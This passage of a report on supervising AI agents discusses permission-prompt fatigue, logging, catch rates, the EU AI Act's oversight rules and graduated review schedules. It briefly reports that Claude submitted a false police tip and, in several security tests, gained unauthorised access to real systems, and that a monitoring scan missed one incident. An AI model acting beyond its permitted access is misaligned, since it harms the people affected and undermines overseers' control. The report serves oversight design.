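A limit is more reliable when it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. For example, an accounts office could let an agent read supplier records and draft payments but give it no login that can send them. Jarmak makes the same point about an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its backups. A warning in the instructions would not have removed that access. After the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

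### Why frequent permission prompts stop working

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, but users approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts.

A 93% approval rate would be right if 93% of the requests were harmless and users refused the rest, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But a user who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, and people are worse at detecting problems when problems are rare. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, spending 30 seconds on each prompt takes 100 minutes. Spending two seconds on each takes less than seven, so users are strongly tempted to skim. A prompt also typically shows a single command, which can look harmless even when the plan it belongs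 to is not.

Experienced users tend to rely less on approval prompts. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when needed instead of approving each step. This is a sensible use of attention, but it can't prevent an irreversible action that takes less than a second.

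The better remedy is to ask users for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox, where it can reach only approved files and websites, cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. A user who spends 100 minutes a day on 200 prompts has 30 seconds for each. With 84% fewer prompts, the user would have 32 and could spend about three minutes on each. An organisation can also test whether the remaining prompts work by adding a few requests that users should refuse and counting how many people approve them.

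### Naming who answers for the result

Every output that matters should have one named person responsible for it. STOC's call for papers requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission, and reviewers remain responsible for reviews they write with AI help.

Naming a responsible person is useful only if that person can stop the work. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists, which would avoid the double bind that Woods described in 1985. The person also needs working time set aside for review. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager at a multinational who planned to use AI to help cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the team's output stayed the same, each remaining engineer would be responsible for four times as much work.

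### Logging enough to find out what happened

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. By most accounts, Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. A stricter duty to report incidents quickly would therefore have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

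The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when they looked, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, so the only check that worked was the recipient's.

Anthropic could reconstruct the event because it had kept a record of what the model did. But a record helps only if someone searches it, and the search can miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. That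 set contained a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious. Most organisations have far fewer transcripts, but they can avoid the original problem by recording what the agent could reach in each run. They can then find every run in which the agent could have sent an email or made a payment.

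Darapaneni and colleagues propose recording a chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for every handover between agents. For an accounts office, a usable log would contain:

- the request, and the version of the model and instructions
- the documents the agent opened
- each action, with its time and its result
- who approved the action, and what that person could see at the time

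The last item is easy to forget. Without it, investigators can establish that a manager approved a payment but not whether the screen showed the account number.

### Tracking the errors that escape

A team should also keep a list of errors that escaped review, noting when each occurred, who found it and when, and which check should have caught it. If customers find most of them, the internal checks are catching too little. The list will always be incomplete, so a team should read it alongside the error rate from its random sample.

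The time between an error and its discovery deserves as much attention as the number of errors. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in one output a week, and the team reads a random fifth of the outputs and notices 70% of the mistakes in them. The chance of finding the mistake in any week is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, so finding it takes about seven weeks on average. If the mistake affects five outputs a week, finding it takes about two weeks. A sampling plan that seems adequate for common mistakes can therefore leave a rare one undiscovered for weeks. For rare mistakes that would do serious harm, the team needs an automatic search of the logs or a block on the action, because more sampling would take too many hours.

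### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on this subject. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and essential public services, but not an assistant that drafts marketing copy.

The article requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. They must allow the people in charge to:

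- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Otherwise, it doesn't require a person to read every output, and it doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch.

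Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If logs were kept only that long, those from Anthropic's January incident could have been deleted before the incident was found in August.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would move the start to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation that may be covered should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

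An organisation could satisfy much of this on paper and still have poor oversight. A reviewer with training, authority and a stop button will miss most errors if they receive 400 outputs and have time to check only 160.

### The case against relying on human review

Some critics think human review is the wrong safeguard. Jeremy Grifski, who teaches programming, argues in The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward* that stories of people catching AI errors, such as invented court cases, should not reassure us, because each one suggests others that nobody caught. He also expects people who only review to lose the skills they need for it, and doubts that anyone can learn to judge code without writing it. Tate and Yang add that overloaded experts leave, and that the junior staff who replace them are more willing to approve work.

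Grifski admits that he skims when he reviews a colleague's code. He checks whether it makes sense and relies on the tests for the rest, because he trusts the person who wrote it. Ordinary review has always depended on that trust. It was meant to be a light second check on work that somebody competent had already thought through, not the only careful reading.

The evidence on catch rates supports the critics too. Programmers who had been told the automatic checks were basic still fixed only 28% of silent defects in their first round. When an assistant is more accurate than its reviewer, overruling it can also add errors.

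Most of these objections have reasonable replies. If senders check their work and answer for it, reviewers have someone to trust again. An organisation can refuse work it has no time to review, so the volume it receives is partly its own choice. Staff can keep their skills by doing some jobs by hand, although a busy manager will be tempted to reclaim that time. Grifski also rejects using a second AI model as the reviewer, so the only remaining option is not to delegate at all. That is right for some jobs, but people working alone also make mistakes, and for many jobs an imperfect check on a good assistant still takes less work than doing the job by hand.

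The criticism is hardest to answer for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent would send 20 payments a year to the wrong account, 15 of them to accounts not on the approved supplier list. A reviewer who catches 70% lets six through. If the bank system blocks payments to unlisted accounts, only five wrong payments reach the reviewer, and one or two get through. Fatigue doesn't affect the block, as it can a reviewer. Review is useful here as a second layer, but an organisation that relies on it alone is taking a risk it could have avoided fairly easily.

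### When to loosen or tighten supervision

Teams should adjust supervision separately for each kind of work as evidence accumulates. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, based only on its record in that class. A good record on matching invoices does not justify letting an agent change bank details. Some actions should always require approval, however good the agent's record. Researchers at Princeton University recommend setting minimum standards before an agent goes into use, with much stricter standards for agents that act alone than for those whose output a person reviews.

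Using a rule like this one, an office could start by reviewing every item of each kind of work, then move to a random sample of one in five, and later one in twenty.

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| 430 checked outputs in a row without a serious error | Moves one step towards lighter review |
| Minor errors in the sample exceed the agreed limit | Moves one step towards fuller review |
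| One serious error, whoever finds it | Returns to full review, finds the cause and restarts the count |
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | Repeats the test on known cases and restarts the count |
| Three months pass without a known change | Repeats the test, in case the service has changed unannounced |

The figure of 430 checks comes from dividing the 300 clean trials needed to show an error rate below 1% by a catch rate of 70%, to allow for errors the checker misses. The rule is designed to tighten checks faster than it loosens them, because an unnecessary month of checks usually does less harm than a serious error that repeats unseen. It will also delay looser checks for some good assistants. An assistant with a true serious-error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 430 checks without the checker catching a serious error.

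The team with 40 hours reads 72 routine outputs a week, so it would need six weeks to check 430 of the same kind. If the outputs were spread evenly over six kinds, checking 430 of each would take about eight months, and the model would probably change before then. Work done in small volumes may therefore never qualify for lighter review on live evidence alone. The office can qualify work sooner by running each new model on past cases, where 300 correct results are enough because the grader already knows the answers.
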